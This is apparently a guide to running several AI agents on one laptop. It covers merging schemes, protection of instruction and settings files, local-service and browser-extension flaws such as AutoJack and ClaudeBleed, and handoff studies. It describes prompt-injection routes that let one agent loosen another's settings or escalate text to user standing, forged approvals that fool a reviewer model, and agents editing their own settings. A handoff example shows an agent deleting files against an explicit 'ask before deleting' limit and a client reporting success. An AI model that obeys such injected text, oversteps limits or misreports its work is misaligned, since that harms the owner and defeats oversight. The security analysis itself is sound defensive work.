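| Two agents with live merging only | 11 | 0.575 |
| Two agents with live merging and instructions to cooperate | 7 | 0.588 |
| Two agents with live merging, instructions, claims and messages | 14 | 0.669 |

Live merging alone scored only 0.031 more than one agent, although two agents running for the same length of time use about twice the computing. The full set of tools scored higher, but Cho and Lee acknowledge that the last step, from 0.588 to 0.669, could be due to chance. The second row shouldn't count against worktrees, because keeping the later of two files is a much cruder merge than Git's and erases work by design.

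The stronger finding is that pairs of agents gave up less often than single agents. Across four programming tasks and three models, a single agent left little more than a stub in 40 of 131 runs, compared with 5 of 94 for pairs in AgentRoom. The difference may have more to do with having a second agent than with how the files merge. However, quality declined with more than two agents.

### Notification followed by repair

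Locks make agents wait, and refused saves make them repeat work. *CoAgent* proposes a program that lets them continue and informs them when something they relied on has changed. It works like this:

1. *Fix the order.* Before the agents start, the program gives each a rank. The final result has to match what the agents would have produced one at a time in that order.
2. *Filter what they read.* An agent sees the changes of agents ranked before it and not those of agents ranked after it.
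3. *Apply changes at once.* Each change goes straight to the real file or database. Beforehand, the program records whatever it would need to reverse the change.
4. *Notify later agents.* If an agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has already read, the later agent receives the new value before its model's next answer. The model judges whether the change matters and repairs only the affected part of its work.
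5. *Undo misplaced changes.* If an earlier-ranked agent makes its change too late, the program reverses the later agents' changes to that item, applies the earlier one and then reapplies the others.
6. *Finish.* The run ends when no agent has changes left to make and no notification is waiting.

Suppose the recorded stock is ten mugs. The coding assistant ranks first and has to enter a stocktake of 20, and the browser assistant ranks second and has to subtract two for a later sale. If the browser assistant acts first, the stock drops to eight, and entering the stocktake would then set the stock to 20 and erase the sale. The program instead undoes the subtraction, enters the 20 and subtracts two again, which leaves 18.

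The fixed order also prevents endless loops of notifications. Suppose *x* and *y* are both 8, and one agent has to set *x* to half of *y* while the other has to set *y* to half of *x*. If each responds to every change by the other, the numbers keep halving forever. If the first agent ranks ahead of the second, it sets *x* to 4 and ignores later changes to *y*. The second agent then sets *y* to 2, and the run ends.

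#### Undoing a change, and actions that have no inverse

Every tool that changes something needs an inverse action. The tool's developer writes three parts: one saves what the inverse will need, one makes the change, and one restores the earlier state. For example, a tool that deletes a database first has to copy the contents. The program deletes these copies when the agent's work becomes final.

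A sent email or a payment can't be undone. The tool's maker marks such actions as unrecoverable, and the program holds them back until all earlier-ranked agents have finished. It then tells the agent it may go ahead. For example, an email listing product prices would wait until an earlier-ranked agent had finished correcting the prices. The agent ranked first never waits, and the delay doesn't protect against an email that the owner didn't want sent.

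Reversible changes can have lasting effects too. If a wrong price appears on the website for 30 seconds, the inverse action restores the old price, but it can't cancel an order that a customer placed during that time.

#### Results for CoAgent

The evaluation used ten pairs of tasks, five from a simulated office and five from running server systems. The researchers wrote the second task of each pair to conflict with the first, and ran each method ten times per pair with DeepSeek's v4-flash model.

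| Method | Speed compared with taking turns | Tokens compared with taking turns | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5× | About the same | 87% of runs ended in a wrong state |
| Locks | 1.04× | Higher | 0.81 deadlocks per run |
| Discard all work after a conflict and restart | 0.93× | 1.83× | 0.95 restarts per run |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | 1.15× | Agents misjudged a notification in 5 of 100 runs |

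In the example of the faulty service and its trial copy, agents that took turns finished in 50.2 seconds. Uncoordinated agents finished in 31.8 seconds but left the faulty version in place. With notification, agents finished in 32.8 seconds with the correct result, because the second agent corrected one setting and kept the rest of its work.

These pairs were designed to conflict, so locks and restarts would add less overhead in ordinary work. The rule in the third row is also harsher than STORM's, because it discards all of an agent's work after a conflict, while STORM rejects one save and returns what changed. The results are therefore not evidence that notification works better than STORM, and nobody seems to have compared the two directly.

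CoAgent also requires every change to go through a tool with a declared effect and, where possible, a way to undo it. This rules out an unrestricted command line, so a separate agent builds suitable tools as others ask for them. The restriction needn't make agents less capable, since an agent limited to these tools solved 63 of 71 server tasks, while one with an unrestricted command line solved 45. But the shop owner can't easily impose it on three finished products that have their own ways of changing files.

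### Matching the method to the files

She can use the first three methods today, with Git and some discipline. STORM, S-Bus, CodeCRDT, AgentRoom and CoAgent are research systems, and all her agents would have to work through whichever one she chose. Many databases already include similar checks, though. *S-Bus* reports that when its own system and two ordinary databases, PostgreSQL and Redis, were given the same tests, none of them accepted an outdated save.

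| Situation | Start with | If the agents have to overlap | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code repository | One worktree per agent, merged one at a time with tests after each merge | Version checks, if every edit can go through one tool | Code that merges cleanly but doesn't fit together |
| A folder of documents | Assigned files, with documents that quote each other given to the same agent | Live merging, in an editor that supports it | Contradictory statements and outdated quotations |
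| A shared database | Short transactions, with a version check on each record | Notification and repair, for long tasks that touch many records | An order or email based on a value that later changes |
| A single desktop | One agent at a time | A separate desktop for each agent | The owner using the mouse while an agent works |

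## Protecting the settings and instruction files that agents read

Locks and version checks treat all files the same way. If the shop owner's desktop client saves a new file in the website's folder, a version check accepts it whether it is a newsletter or instructions that her coding assistant will later load. Instruction files need extra protection because changing them can change what the other agent does.

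### Instruction files, settings files and stored memory

An instruction file is text that an agent loads when it starts work and treats as guidance. A settings file sets an agent's permissions, tool servers or automatic commands. Stored memory is what an agent has saved from earlier sessions, such as the owner's preferences. All three are usually plain text, so another company's agent can edit them like any other document.

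| | Instruction file | Settings file | Stored memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it loads | At the start of a session, and sometimes when the agent opens another folder | Usually at the start of a session | At the start of a session, and sometimes again after each save |
| Where it applies | All of a user's projects, or one project | An organisation, a user or one project | All of a user's projects, or one project |
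| Does a person see a change first? | Usually not | Sometimes, depending on the product and the setting | Usually not, because the agent writes it |

*What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examined how 12 agents assemble the text they send to a model. Instruction files in the user's home folder normally load every time, and those in a project load only when the agent starts there. But Gemini CLI also searches the project's subfolders, and when Claude Code opens a file, it loads the instruction file in that file's folder. Four agents let one instruction file import another. An owner who reads only the file at the top of a project can therefore miss much of what her agent is instructed to do.

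Skills, which are packages of task instructions, raise the same problem. Nine of the 12 agents load them from the same folder in the user's home directory, so one change there can affect all nine. Claude Code, Codex, Qwen Code and OpenClaw also watch their skill folders and load changes during a session.

An instruction file influences what an agent tries to do, while a settings file determines what its host program allows. Anthropic says that the Claude Code program enforces permission rules and that instruction files cannot change them. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* draws the same distinction for Codex. A bad instruction file might lead the coding assistant to attempt a deletion, and a bad settings file could remove the approval request that would have stopped it.

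A project's settings can also override the user's own. In Claude Code, an organisation's managed settings take priority, followed by command-line options, the project's local settings, its shared settings and finally the user's settings. Anthropic makes exceptions for the riskiest choices. According to its *Permission modes*, a project cannot turn on the mode that skips permission prompts or "auto mode", in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place.

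Under the second exception, Claude Code ignores a project's request for auto mode, but it then uses the product's default instead of the user's own setting. In recent versions that default is usually auto mode. An owner who wants to approve actions herself can check the mode in the status bar or set it with a command-line option when she starts the program.

### Protection that stops at the vendor's own files

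A product can protect its own settings without protecting those of other products. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a built-in profile that lets Codex edit a project but keeps the project's `.codex` folder read-only. Codex can still write to the rest of the project, which may contain another product's settings.

In September 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed in Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* that outside text could lead one coding agent to loosen another's restrictions. In March 2026, Kaplan independently found the same weakness between Claude Code and Codex. In both demonstrations, the agent that changed the settings acted as a confused deputy.

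Rehberger reported his demonstration involving GitHub Copilot to Microsoft, which didn't consider the problem severe enough for an immediate fix, though he wrote that the team might improve its protections. Kaplan had told OpenAI that an earlier version of Codex would rewrite its own settings, and later versions were much more likely to refuse. Kaplan doesn't report any vendor response to the cross-agent problem.

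Vendors would struggle to solve this by protecting each other's files one by one. Li and colleagues list 18 settings files for eight products, and eight of those files are inside project folders. If each product had to guard the files of the other seven, vendors would have to maintain 56 combinations. They would also have to update every other product whenever a new one was released or an existing one moved its settings.

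A general rule would be easier to maintain. Embrace The Red suggests that agents should at least ask before writing to any file or folder whose name starts with a dot, since many products keep their settings there. According to Anthropic, Claude Code already asks before writing to some of these folders, including `.vscode`, where Copilot stores many of its settings. But the rule would not cover instruction files whose names don't start with a dot, such as `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md`.

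The owner also cannot assume that every product protects its own settings. In a mode that runs most actions without approval, ten of the 12 agents that Li and colleagues studied could change their own settings, while Claude Code and Aider still asked for approval. In *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, a short comment on Rehberger's finding, Willison (2025) concluded that he needed to start running his agents in a locked-down container. This makes the user responsible for protection, but it works without any agreement between vendors.

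### How text gains standing or outlasts its session

Model providers train their models to give some parts of the context more weight than others. The host's built-in instructions rank highest, at the system level, followed by the user's requests and then tool results, including web pages. A sentence in an instruction file therefore normally carries more weight than the same sentence on a web page. Two papers from 2026 measured whether low-trust text could gain a higher rank, and one also measured whether it could remain in effect after its session ended.

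| | He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Gets Root* | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 2026 | September 2026 |
| Products affected | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 |
| What they tested | 13 harmful goals on each product | 1,761 routes from one source of text to another with higher standing or longer effect |
| Main result | All 13 goals achieved on every product | With GPT-5.5, text reached its destination on 1,315 routes and changed later behaviour on 1,034 |
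| Vendor changes reported | None | New versions of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline |

The six products in the August paper were Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Kimi and OpenCode. The September paper includes all six and adds Aider, Cline, Goose, Pi-mono, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent.

He and colleagues counted a goal as achieved if any of up to ten attempts succeeded. When text gained user-level standing and no reviewer checked the agent's actions, the success rate per attempt ranged from 31.7% for Claude Code to 100% for Codex. If attempts were independent, even a 31.7% rate would give about a 98% chance of at least one success in ten. The full scores are therefore a poor guide to how often a single encounter with such text would cause harm.

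Older methods that gave the text only the authority of a tool result did much worse. They achieved none of the 13 goals on Claude Code, Codex or Kimi, though one method achieved seven on Gemini CLI. The text's higher authority in the newer method probably explains much of the difference, but the tests also changed the wording and how the work was arranged. In one comparison, the agent that refused had first inspected the program it was supposed to run, while the agent that complied ran it directly.

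Three of the products have an automatic reviewer, a second model that decides whether an action may proceed. These reviewers didn't stop any of the 13 goals from being achieved. In one case, the reviewer correctly judged an action to be high-risk but approved it anyway, because text from a project file appeared in the record as the user's own approval. Nothing checked where that text came from. To fix this, the host would have to preserve the text's origin each time it copies the text into a new context.

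Li and colleagues' tool placed a harmless test instruction in a low-trust source, removed it after the first session and started a second session with an unrelated task. The results are good evidence that text can outlast its source. But the 59% figure (1,034 of 1,761 routes) is a share of deliberately constructed tests and doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary work. It also varied from 39% for Aider to 78% for Cline, and OpenClaw alone supplied more than a quarter of the routes.

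Text from one project could also reach others. In Gemini CLI, the built-in memory tool could save notes for all of the user's projects, even when a sandbox was supposed to confine the agent to one. The sandbox's limits didn't apply to that tool, so anyone relying on a sandbox should check whether it also covers memory.

Protecting the files discussed here would not prevent every escalation of this kind. Li and colleagues verified 282 sources of text that could contribute to one. Settings files accounted for 97 of these and instruction and memory files for 68, together 59% of the total. Another 79 were skills, tool servers and similar add-ons. The remaining 38 were details that the host collects itself, such as file names and recent entries in a project's Git history.

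Products can also give the same file different levels of authority. Both papers report that Codex places `AGENTS.md` at user level, while Kimi and OpenCode place it at system level. The papers disagree about Gemini CLI's instruction file, possibly because they tested different versions.

OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged the September findings. Li and colleagues say the new versions of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline reduce the threat, but they don't describe the changes or report a second test. The shop owner should install the updates, but no published result shows that they close every route.

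### What trusting a project allows

Many coding agents ask whether the user trusts a project before they load its settings. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) examined the effects of that answer in Codex and Claude Code. Both support hooks, commands that the host runs automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session.

Codex has two checks. Since version 0.122.0, it has loaded a project's hooks only if the user trusts the project. Version 0.129.0 added a review of each hook's definition, the entry in a settings file that specifies what to run. Codex stores a hash of the approved definition, a short fingerprint that almost certainly changes if the text does. If *d* is the approved definition, *d*′ the current one and *h* the hash function, the hook runs without another review only if

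*h*(*d*′) = *h*(*d*).

Suppose the definition says to run a script, and someone later changes the script but not the definition. The two hashes still match, so Codex runs the new script without asking again. To cover this case, the approval would also need hashes of the script and every file it loads. Even those hashes would miss anything the script downloads while it runs.

The second review also applies only to hooks. This table shows what each decision covered in August 2026, when Datadog Security Labs published its account.

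| Decision | What it allows | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting a project in Codex | The project's settings, including local tool servers that start immediately | The code those tool servers run |
| Approving a hook in Codex | That exact definition | The scripts and other files it refers to |
| Trusting a project in Claude Code | The project's settings, including its hooks | Each hook, and programs from the project that those settings can cause to run at startup |

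In both products, code from the project could run before the user typed a request. The model had not yet made any decisions, so a model better at recognising suspicious text wouldn't have helped.

Datadog Security Labs cites two real cases of related tricks. In one, fake recruiters persuaded developers to open and trust malicious projects, and a code editor then ran tasks from those projects. In the other, three malicious software packages installed hooks in Claude Code that ran whenever the user reopened an affected project. Datadog is developing a product against such attacks, but its main advice doesn't require such a product.

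### A procedure for the shop owner

The inventory from earlier tells her which files to protect. She can then work through these steps:

1. *Keep settings outside shared folders.* She can move permissions into user-level files, or into managed files that no project can override. In Claude Code and Codex, managed settings can forbid the most permissive modes, though Kaplan notes that neither product comes with such limits switched on.
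2. *Make the files read-only to agents.* Marking a file as read-only is weak protection, because an agent running under her account can usually remove the mark. Limits that the operating system enforces are stronger. In Codex, she can create a permission profile that makes named folders read-only, and she should include other products' settings and instruction files. OpenAI warns that Codex ignores these profiles if an older sandbox setting is active in any settings file it uses.
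3. *Review every change.* For project files, version control can show her the differences before she accepts them. She should look for new files as well as edits, because in some products a new instruction file can replace one she has already approved. She also has to read any file that an instruction file imports.
4. *Approve again when the content changes.* Codex does this for hook definitions. For everything else, she can treat an updated project as a new one and repeat the review before starting an agent there.
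5. *Compare the files with a known copy.* She can keep approved versions where no agent can write and compare them before each session. This should include user-level settings and stored memory, which a project's version control normally doesn't cover. If an agent changes one of these files during a session, she should end the session and restore the file before starting another.
6. *Open unfamiliar projects without automatic commands.* Datadog Security Labs recommends treating trust in a project like running its setup script. If she wouldn't run the script on her laptop, she should use a disposable environment, such as a temporary virtual machine, that contains none of her logins. Searching the project for suspicious settings is useful, but finding nothing doesn't prove that it is safe.

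After the second step, she should test the restriction by asking each agent to add a harmless line to a copy of a protected file in the same folder. She shouldn't rely on the documentation alone. According to the guide from Duke University, as of April 2026 Codex could read nearly anything on a computer even when its settings should have prevented this. A failed limit on writing would be just as easy to overlook.

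### The cost of locking the files

Some people want their agents to maintain these files. A coding assistant that works out how to run the shop's tests can save the command in its instruction file so it doesn't have to search for it next time. OpenClaw and Hermes Agent are advertised as able to create their own skills. If the shop owner locks every file, she has to enter such information by hand or let the assistant search for it again each time.

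Locking settings can also interfere with Claude Code itself. Anthropic says the program sometimes writes to the user-level settings file, so making that file read-only may prevent it from saving a choice the user made. Kaplan considers a ban on writing to settings more durable than relying on the model to refuse, but adds that the ban may limit legitimate work. The ban still seems worthwhile for settings, because they change rarely and one bad change can remove the approval requests that protect everything else.

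For instruction files, a compromise is to let the agent write suggestions in a separate file that no agent loads automatically. The owner reads each suggestion and copies the useful ones into the real file. Reviewing five suggestions a week, at a minute each, would take her a little over four hours a year. The suggestions have to be short because she is unlikely to read several pages with the same care.

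Stored memory is harder to review because an agent may add notes faster than anyone will read them. If the product allows it, she could turn memory off in sessions that read strangers' emails or web pages and keep it on when the coding assistant works only with her own files. Her browser assistant would then forget her preferences after each session, but she could write the ones she wants to keep into its instruction file herself.

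## Securing local services and links between browser and desktop

One program can still send requests to another when read-only settings are in place. On the shop owner's laptop, a tool server may be listening on a port, and her browser may pass messages to her desktop client. A stranger who can use one of these connections does not need to change any file to make the receiving program act.

### Why a local connection proves little

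A local service is a program that accepts connections from other programs on the same computer. It usually listens on the loopback address, 127.0.0.1 (also called "localhost"), which other computers cannot reach. Many developers consider this enough protection and see no point in requiring a password, reasoning that only programs the owner installed can connect.

But browsers also run code that the owner never installed, because most web pages contain scripts that run on the computer displaying the page. A script's request to a local service therefore comes from inside the computer, wherever the script's author is. Browsers restrict these requests, and many local services depend on those restrictions.

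A browsing agent increases the risk that a web page will send requests to local services. It opens pages that the owner didn't choose and may never see, sometimes because of text on an earlier page. If it also has a tool that runs code, that tool can contact local services without going through a browser. Suppose the coding assistant has started a tool server for the shop's stock database, and the browser assistant then opens a supplier's page. If the tool server accepts requests from any local connection, it may carry out one from the supplier's page.

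### What a service can check about a caller

An *origin* is the protocol, site name and port of the page a script came from. The browser adds it to many requests, and the script can't change it. A *host check* compares the name the caller used for the service with the names the service expects, such as localhost. An *authentication token* is a secret string a program must include in its requests.

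| Check | What it establishes | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Local connections only | The request came from this computer | Any program or web page script running there |
| Host check | The caller used an expected name for the service | A program outside the browser that states the expected name |
| Origin check | The script ran on an expected website | Another party's script on the same site, or a program outside the browser |
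| Authentication token | The caller has the secret | A program that can read the secret, or a client that acts for the wrong party |

A token is the strongest of these defenses, but it protects better against web pages than against other agents. It is often stored in a settings file, which a coding assistant with unrestricted command-line access can read.

### AutoJack

In June 2026, Microsoft published research, which it calls AutoJack, showing how a web page could use a browsing agent to start programs on a developer's computer. The attack used a local service that starts tool servers for AutoGen Studio, a program for trying out systems of several agents. In the test, a separate agent on the same computer opened a web page to summarise it. A script on that page connected to the service and got it to start the Calculator, which ran under the developer's account, as any other program would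 have.

Three protections were missing:

1. *A reliable check of the caller.* The service accepted connections only from local origins. According to Microsoft, the agent's browser passed this check because it ran on the same computer.
2. *Authentication.* AutoGen Studio's login check skipped MCP connections, because its developers expected the MCP code to do its own check. That code never did. Turning on the login protected other parts of the program and left this one open.
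3. *A limit on what to run.* The request contained the command for starting a tool server, and the service ran it without checking that the program was a tool server.

Microsoft's explanation of the first gap is incomplete. A browser normally reports a page's origin even when an agent controls the browser, so a page from outside the computer should have failed the check. Microsoft calls its demonstration local, so the test page may have come from the same computer. The warning still applies to agents that can run code, because a program outside the browser can report any origin.

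The maintainers closed the second and third gaps. AutoGen Studio now stores the command on the server under a single-use identifier and refuses unknown identifiers. MCP connections also go through the normal login check, though this presumably does little for a developer who has set the login to "none". Microsoft doesn't mention changing the origin check or adding a list of permitted programs, though it recommends such a list to other developers.

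Reports conflict about who was exposed. Microsoft says that the affected code never appeared in a release on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the usual source of Python software. The Hacker News (2026) downloaded two pre-release packages from PyPI, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2, and found the unprotected service in both.

Microsoft's own text largely resolves this. The inspection it describes covered only the stable release, 0.4.2.2, which has no MCP service. Elsewhere it says the login check was skipped in "the version on PyPI", which can hardly mean 0.4.2.2, because Microsoft found no MCP addresses in that release. The stable release was unaffected, but anyone who had installed one of the two pre-releases was exposed. This was probably a small group, because Python's installer fetches pre-releases only on request. In June, PyPI had no repaired package for them, so they had to get the corrected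 code from the project's public repository. Neither source reports a real attack.

### How a website can reach a local tool server

AutoJack needed an agent on the computer. Another technique, DNS rebinding, can work through the owner's ordinary browser.

A browser's same-origin policy generally lets a script read responses only from the site it came from. The browser identifies that site by name, and the Domain Name System (DNS) translates the name into a network address. The site's owner controls which address the name maps to and can change it after the page has loaded. If the owner changes it to 127.0.0.1, the browser sends the script's requests to the user's own computer but still treats them as requests to the original site.

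A tool server can recognise these requests because they still contain the outside site's name as the host, so a host check would refuse them. An origin check would refuse them too, if they include an origin. Requiring a token would also block them, because the script doesn't have one.

The official Python kit for building MCP tool servers did not switch on such protection by default. According to the advisory published by Mondoo, a server was at risk if it ran over HTTP on localhost without authentication and its developer had not configured the protection. A malicious website could then have called the server's tools on the user's behalf. Version 1.23.0 switches the protection on automatically for servers that use the kit's standard FastMCP component and listen on 127.0.0.1 or localhost. Developers who use the kit's lower-level parts still have to configure it themselves.

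Playwright's tool server, a Microsoft product that lets agents control a browser, had a similar fault. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9611* (2026) states that versions before 0.0.40 did not check the origin of incoming connections. A stray request could therefore reach tools that click and type. The two advisories rate the severity of the faults at 7.6 and 7.2 out of 10, but these scores don't estimate how often anyone exploits them.

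The shop owner may not be able to fix the Python problem with a single update, because each tool server can include its own copy of the kit. She has to update each server, or ask its maker which version of the kit it contains. The problem doesn't affect stdio servers, so stdio is the simpler choice if only one host needs the server.

### ClaudeBleed and the missing check on the sender

Browser extensions can add scripts to a web page, and an origin check can't distinguish those scripts from the page's own. Anthropic's Chrome extension, an assistant that works in the user's logged-in browser, had this problem for months.

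An earlier flaw had led Anthropic to tighten the origin check. The extension used to trust every subdomain of Claude's website, and a fault in one of them let attackers run scripts there. BeyondMachines' *Anthropic patches ShadowPrompt vulnerability in Claude Chrome extension* reports that version 1.0.41, from January 2026, accepted messages only from the main site.

In April, the browser security company LayerX found that the stricter check was not enough. Another extension could run a script on Claude's main site, and Claude's extension would accept that script's commands as if they came from the site. According to LayerX, the other extension needed no special permissions. In its demonstrations, Claude shared a private Google Drive file with an outsider, sent an email and copied private source code. LayerX named the flaw ClaudeBleed and called Claude a confused deputy.

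Approval requests gave little protection. LayerX could satisfy them by repeatedly giving general agreement, because Claude didn't tie an approval to a specific action. LayerX also changed the text on a web page so that a file-sharing button seemed to do something harmless.

LayerX reported the issue to Anthropic on 27 April. Anthropic replied the next day that it already knew about it and that a coming release would remove the part of the extension that received these messages. The release came out on 6 May but still contained that part. This table shows what Anthropic changed over the year and what it did not fix.

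| Version | Change | What a rogue extension could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0.41 (January) | Messages only from Claude's main website | Send any command from that site |
| 1.0.70 (May) | More approval requests | Start a session that skipped the requests |
| 1.0.72 (May) | Only nine fixed tasks available to outside callers | Imitate the click that starts a task |
| 1.0.80 (July) | None to the code for that click | The same |

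The last two rows come from a July report by The Hacker News (2026) on findings by Manifold Security. The site's journalists unpacked version 1.0.80 themselves and confirmed that the extension still didn't check whether a person had made the click. The nine tasks include reading the user's email, latest document and calendar. In the default mode, the user would have to approve the task, but in the mode called "Act without asking" it would run without approval.

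Limiting the tasks helped, since a script could no longer write its own instructions. But Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) points out that the change did not restrict who could request those tasks. LayerX had recommended accepting messages only from named extensions, signing requests, and making each approval valid only once, for one action.

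Anthropic closed Manifold's report about the click because an earlier report already covered the underlying problem, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". It treated a second report, about a setting that skips approvals, as informational because only the extension could use that setting. Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment for *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension*. LayerX and Manifold both sell security products, but The Hacker News's inspection and Anthropic's statement support their main finding.

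The extension has since left its test phase. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a second safeguard, a classifier that checks whether each action is safe and matches the user's request. This may stop some harmful actions, but the classifier doesn't establish who made the request, so an action that follows a forged request would still match it. Anthropic has not confirmed a complete fix in these accounts, so the shop owner should treat the flaw as open.

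If she uses this extension, she can turn off "Act without asking" and remove other extensions that can change Claude's website. A separate browser profile with no other extensions would be better, because Chrome installs extensions separately in each profile. However, she would have to log in again to each site she wants the assistant to use.

### Instructions from a signed-in web page

ClaudeBleed let a rogue extension use an agent in the browser. A flaw in Dispatch, a feature for sending tasks from a phone to Claude Desktop, let such an extension use an agent on the desktop. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (6 November 2026), Dispatch also accepted instructions from an ordinary signed-in session on Claude's website, so an extension that could run scripts there could send instructions as the user.

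In a test by Forever Security, an endpoint security company, this was enough to make Claude Desktop install a package that opened the Calculator. Claude did not go ahead with the unfamiliar package until the script sent reassurance in the user's name. Claude Desktop also showed approval requests, but they appeared on the web page that the extension controlled, so the script could approve them. The script could not have approved a request in the desktop client's own window.

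Weizman, in *ThisBash Escape*, argues that a signed-in web session does not show that the user authorised a command on the computer. A login identifies an account, and any script that can act within the session can use that login. Weizman adds that Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions also allow the attack, but the published account includes no test of either. An attack on a second computer signed in to the same account is also plausible but untested.

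Forever Security reported the flaw in May. Anthropic accepted the report as valid but closed it as a duplicate of its own finding. On 13 October it told the researchers that it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of the month. According to the feature's help page in early November, new users could no longer get it, but some existing customers could keep using it for now. Removing a feature fixes a flaw more reliably than adding another approval request, if the removal is completed. Until then, an owner who has Dispatch should turn it off unless she needs it.

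### A browser link that came with a desktop client

Native messaging lets a browser extension start a program on the computer and exchange messages with it. A registration file names the program and the extensions that may start it. The program runs outside the browser's sandbox, with all the permissions of the user's account. Like a stdio tool server, it doesn't appear in a list of listening ports.

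In April 2026, the security researcher Alexander Hanff found such a file in his Brave browser, although he had never installed a Claude extension. He traced it to Claude Desktop in That Privacy Guy's *Anthropic silently installed a spyware bridge on my machine*. On a second Mac, the program had written the same file into folders for seven browsers and authorised three extensions to use the link. Of those browsers, only Brave and Chrome appeared among the installed applications. Hanff reports that if the file is deleted, Claude Desktop writes it again when it starts. Its logs recorded 31 such installations.

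The link was probably meant for browser control from Claude Desktop, which Anthropic announced in its *Claude in Chrome release notes* for 18 December 2025. The Chrome file on Hanff's second Mac dates from two days later. This feature explains the file in Chrome better than the files in other browsers. Claude Desktop had also registered its link with Brave and Arc, although Anthropic's documentation at the time said that its browser integration for Claude Code didn't support either.

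Hanff describes the link as dormant spyware. Malwarebytes' *Researcher claims Claude Desktop installs “spyware” on macOS* (2026) calls that label unfair but agrees that the link expands the attack surface, the number of ways into a system. Malwarebytes' description seems better because the program does nothing until a matching extension calls it. Hanff presents his attack scenarios as possibilities and found no evidence that the program had collected or sent any data.

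Hanff also writes that, by Anthropic's measurements, prompt injection succeeds against the extension about one time in four. The figure he cites, 23.6%, comes from deliberate attacks without the extension's defences, and the rate with them was 11.2%. That is still high for a tool with access to someone's logins, and a link to the desktop would let a successful attack reach more.

Native messaging checks which extension is calling, which Claude's extension didn't do in the ClaudeBleed case. The check can't help if an approved extension acts on instructions from the wrong party. Separate browser profiles don't help much either because, as Hanff notes, the registration on macOS applies to the whole browser.

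He asked Anthropic to get consent first, to register the link only in the browser the user chooses, and to let users see and remove such links in Claude Desktop's settings. Malwarebytes also asked Anthropic for a response and promised to add any reply to its article, which still had none in late August 2026. Neither account reports a change to the program. Their evidence covers only macOS, so it doesn't show what Claude Desktop does on Windows.

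### An acceptance check for the laptop

The shop owner can start from the ports and extensions she found during her inventory. She should repeat this check after installing or updating an agent, because an update can restore a link she has removed.

1. *No needless listening ports.* For each open port, she should be able to name the program and the task that needs it. She closes the rest, and switches tool servers to stdio where a single host uses them. The remaining ports should accept connections only from the laptop itself, which keeps out other computers but not local agents.
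2. *A token for each client.* A request without a token should fail, even if it asks only for a list of tools. Each host needs its own token, so that she can withdraw one without disconnecting the others. If a service has no authentication, she should run it only while she needs it and keep browsing agents closed during that time.
3. *Verified hosts and senders.* Python tool servers should contain version 1.23.0 or later of the MCP kit, with the protection switched on, and Playwright's server should be version 0.0.40 or later. For browser assistants, she needs the maker's confirmation that the extension identifies the sender of each command as well as the website. Without it, she should keep approvals on and use a profile with no other extensions.
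4. *No unused links.* She removes extensions she doesn't use, turns off remote control features, and looks for native messaging registrations in every browser's folder. After restarting the desktop client, she looks again. If a registration has returned and the client has no setting to prevent it, she has to choose between keeping the link and removing the client.
5. *Browsing agents away from local services.* An agent that reads strangers' pages should not be able to connect to the laptop's loopback address or to other devices on the home network. Microsoft suggests running it as a different user, in a container or in a virtual machine. A different user account protects her files, but accounts on the same computer normally share the loopback address, so the agent could still reach every open port. A container or virtual machine with its own network can prevent that, if she also blocks its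 route back to the laptop. Her browser assistant works inside her everyday browser and can't easily move, so she should stop the stock database's tool server before asking it to visit a supplier's page.

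## Handing tasks and reports from one agent to another

Even if a local service verifies which agent is calling, it can carry out something the owner never asked for, because the calling agent may have changed the owner's request. In a handoff, one agent passes a task, result or report to another. The receiver usually works from a short text the sender wrote and doesn't see the conversation behind it.

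### How "ask before deleting" gets lost

The shop owner's newsletters folder holds 25 old drafts and 15 finished issues, some of which she reuses every year. She tells her desktop client, "Tidy the old drafts, but ask before deleting." The client passes the job to the coding assistant, which can handle many files quickly from its command line. The client writes, "Clean up the folder. Nothing from before March is in use."

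The coding assistant finds 31 files from before March, including six finished issues. It deletes them all and replies that the folder is clean. The client then tells the owner that her drafts are tidy.

Neither agent disobeyed the message it received. The client deleted nothing, and nobody had told the coding assistant to ask. The deletion was still unauthorised, because the owner had ruled it out without her consent and the client had no power to change that. The client's message left out or altered four things:

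| | Before the handoff | What the coding assistant received |
|---|---|---|
| Exact words | Tidy the old drafts | Clean up the folder |
| Limit | Ask before deleting | Nothing |
| Source of each fact | The client guessed from the dates that nobody used the older files | The guess, stated as a fact |
| Who may approve | The owner | Nothing |

A more careful coding assistant might have asked before deleting 31 files, but it would probably have asked the client, which might have said yes. The owner can avoid the problem by giving the job directly to the agent that will do it. If the client has to pass the job on, it can quote her sentence in full, which is only eight words long.

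### How often handoffs lose limits

The position paper *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) introduces the term "constraint drift" for the process by which a limit becomes less binding as agents pass work to one another. The limit may still appear in the text, but only as something to consider.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested this with invented office tasks, such as sharing a document that still lacked a security approval. One model call identified the missing approval, another wrote the handoff, and a third chose an action without access to the full policy. In all 1,296 trials, the first call had identified the limit correctly. These are some of the handoffs they compared, with 72 or 120 trials for each altered version:

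| Handoff | Limit weakened or lost | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Limit stated in full | 0% | 0% |
| Shortened, but with fixed fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| Limit worked into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated assurances of low risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Approval left for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Summarised several times | 97.2% | 31.9% |

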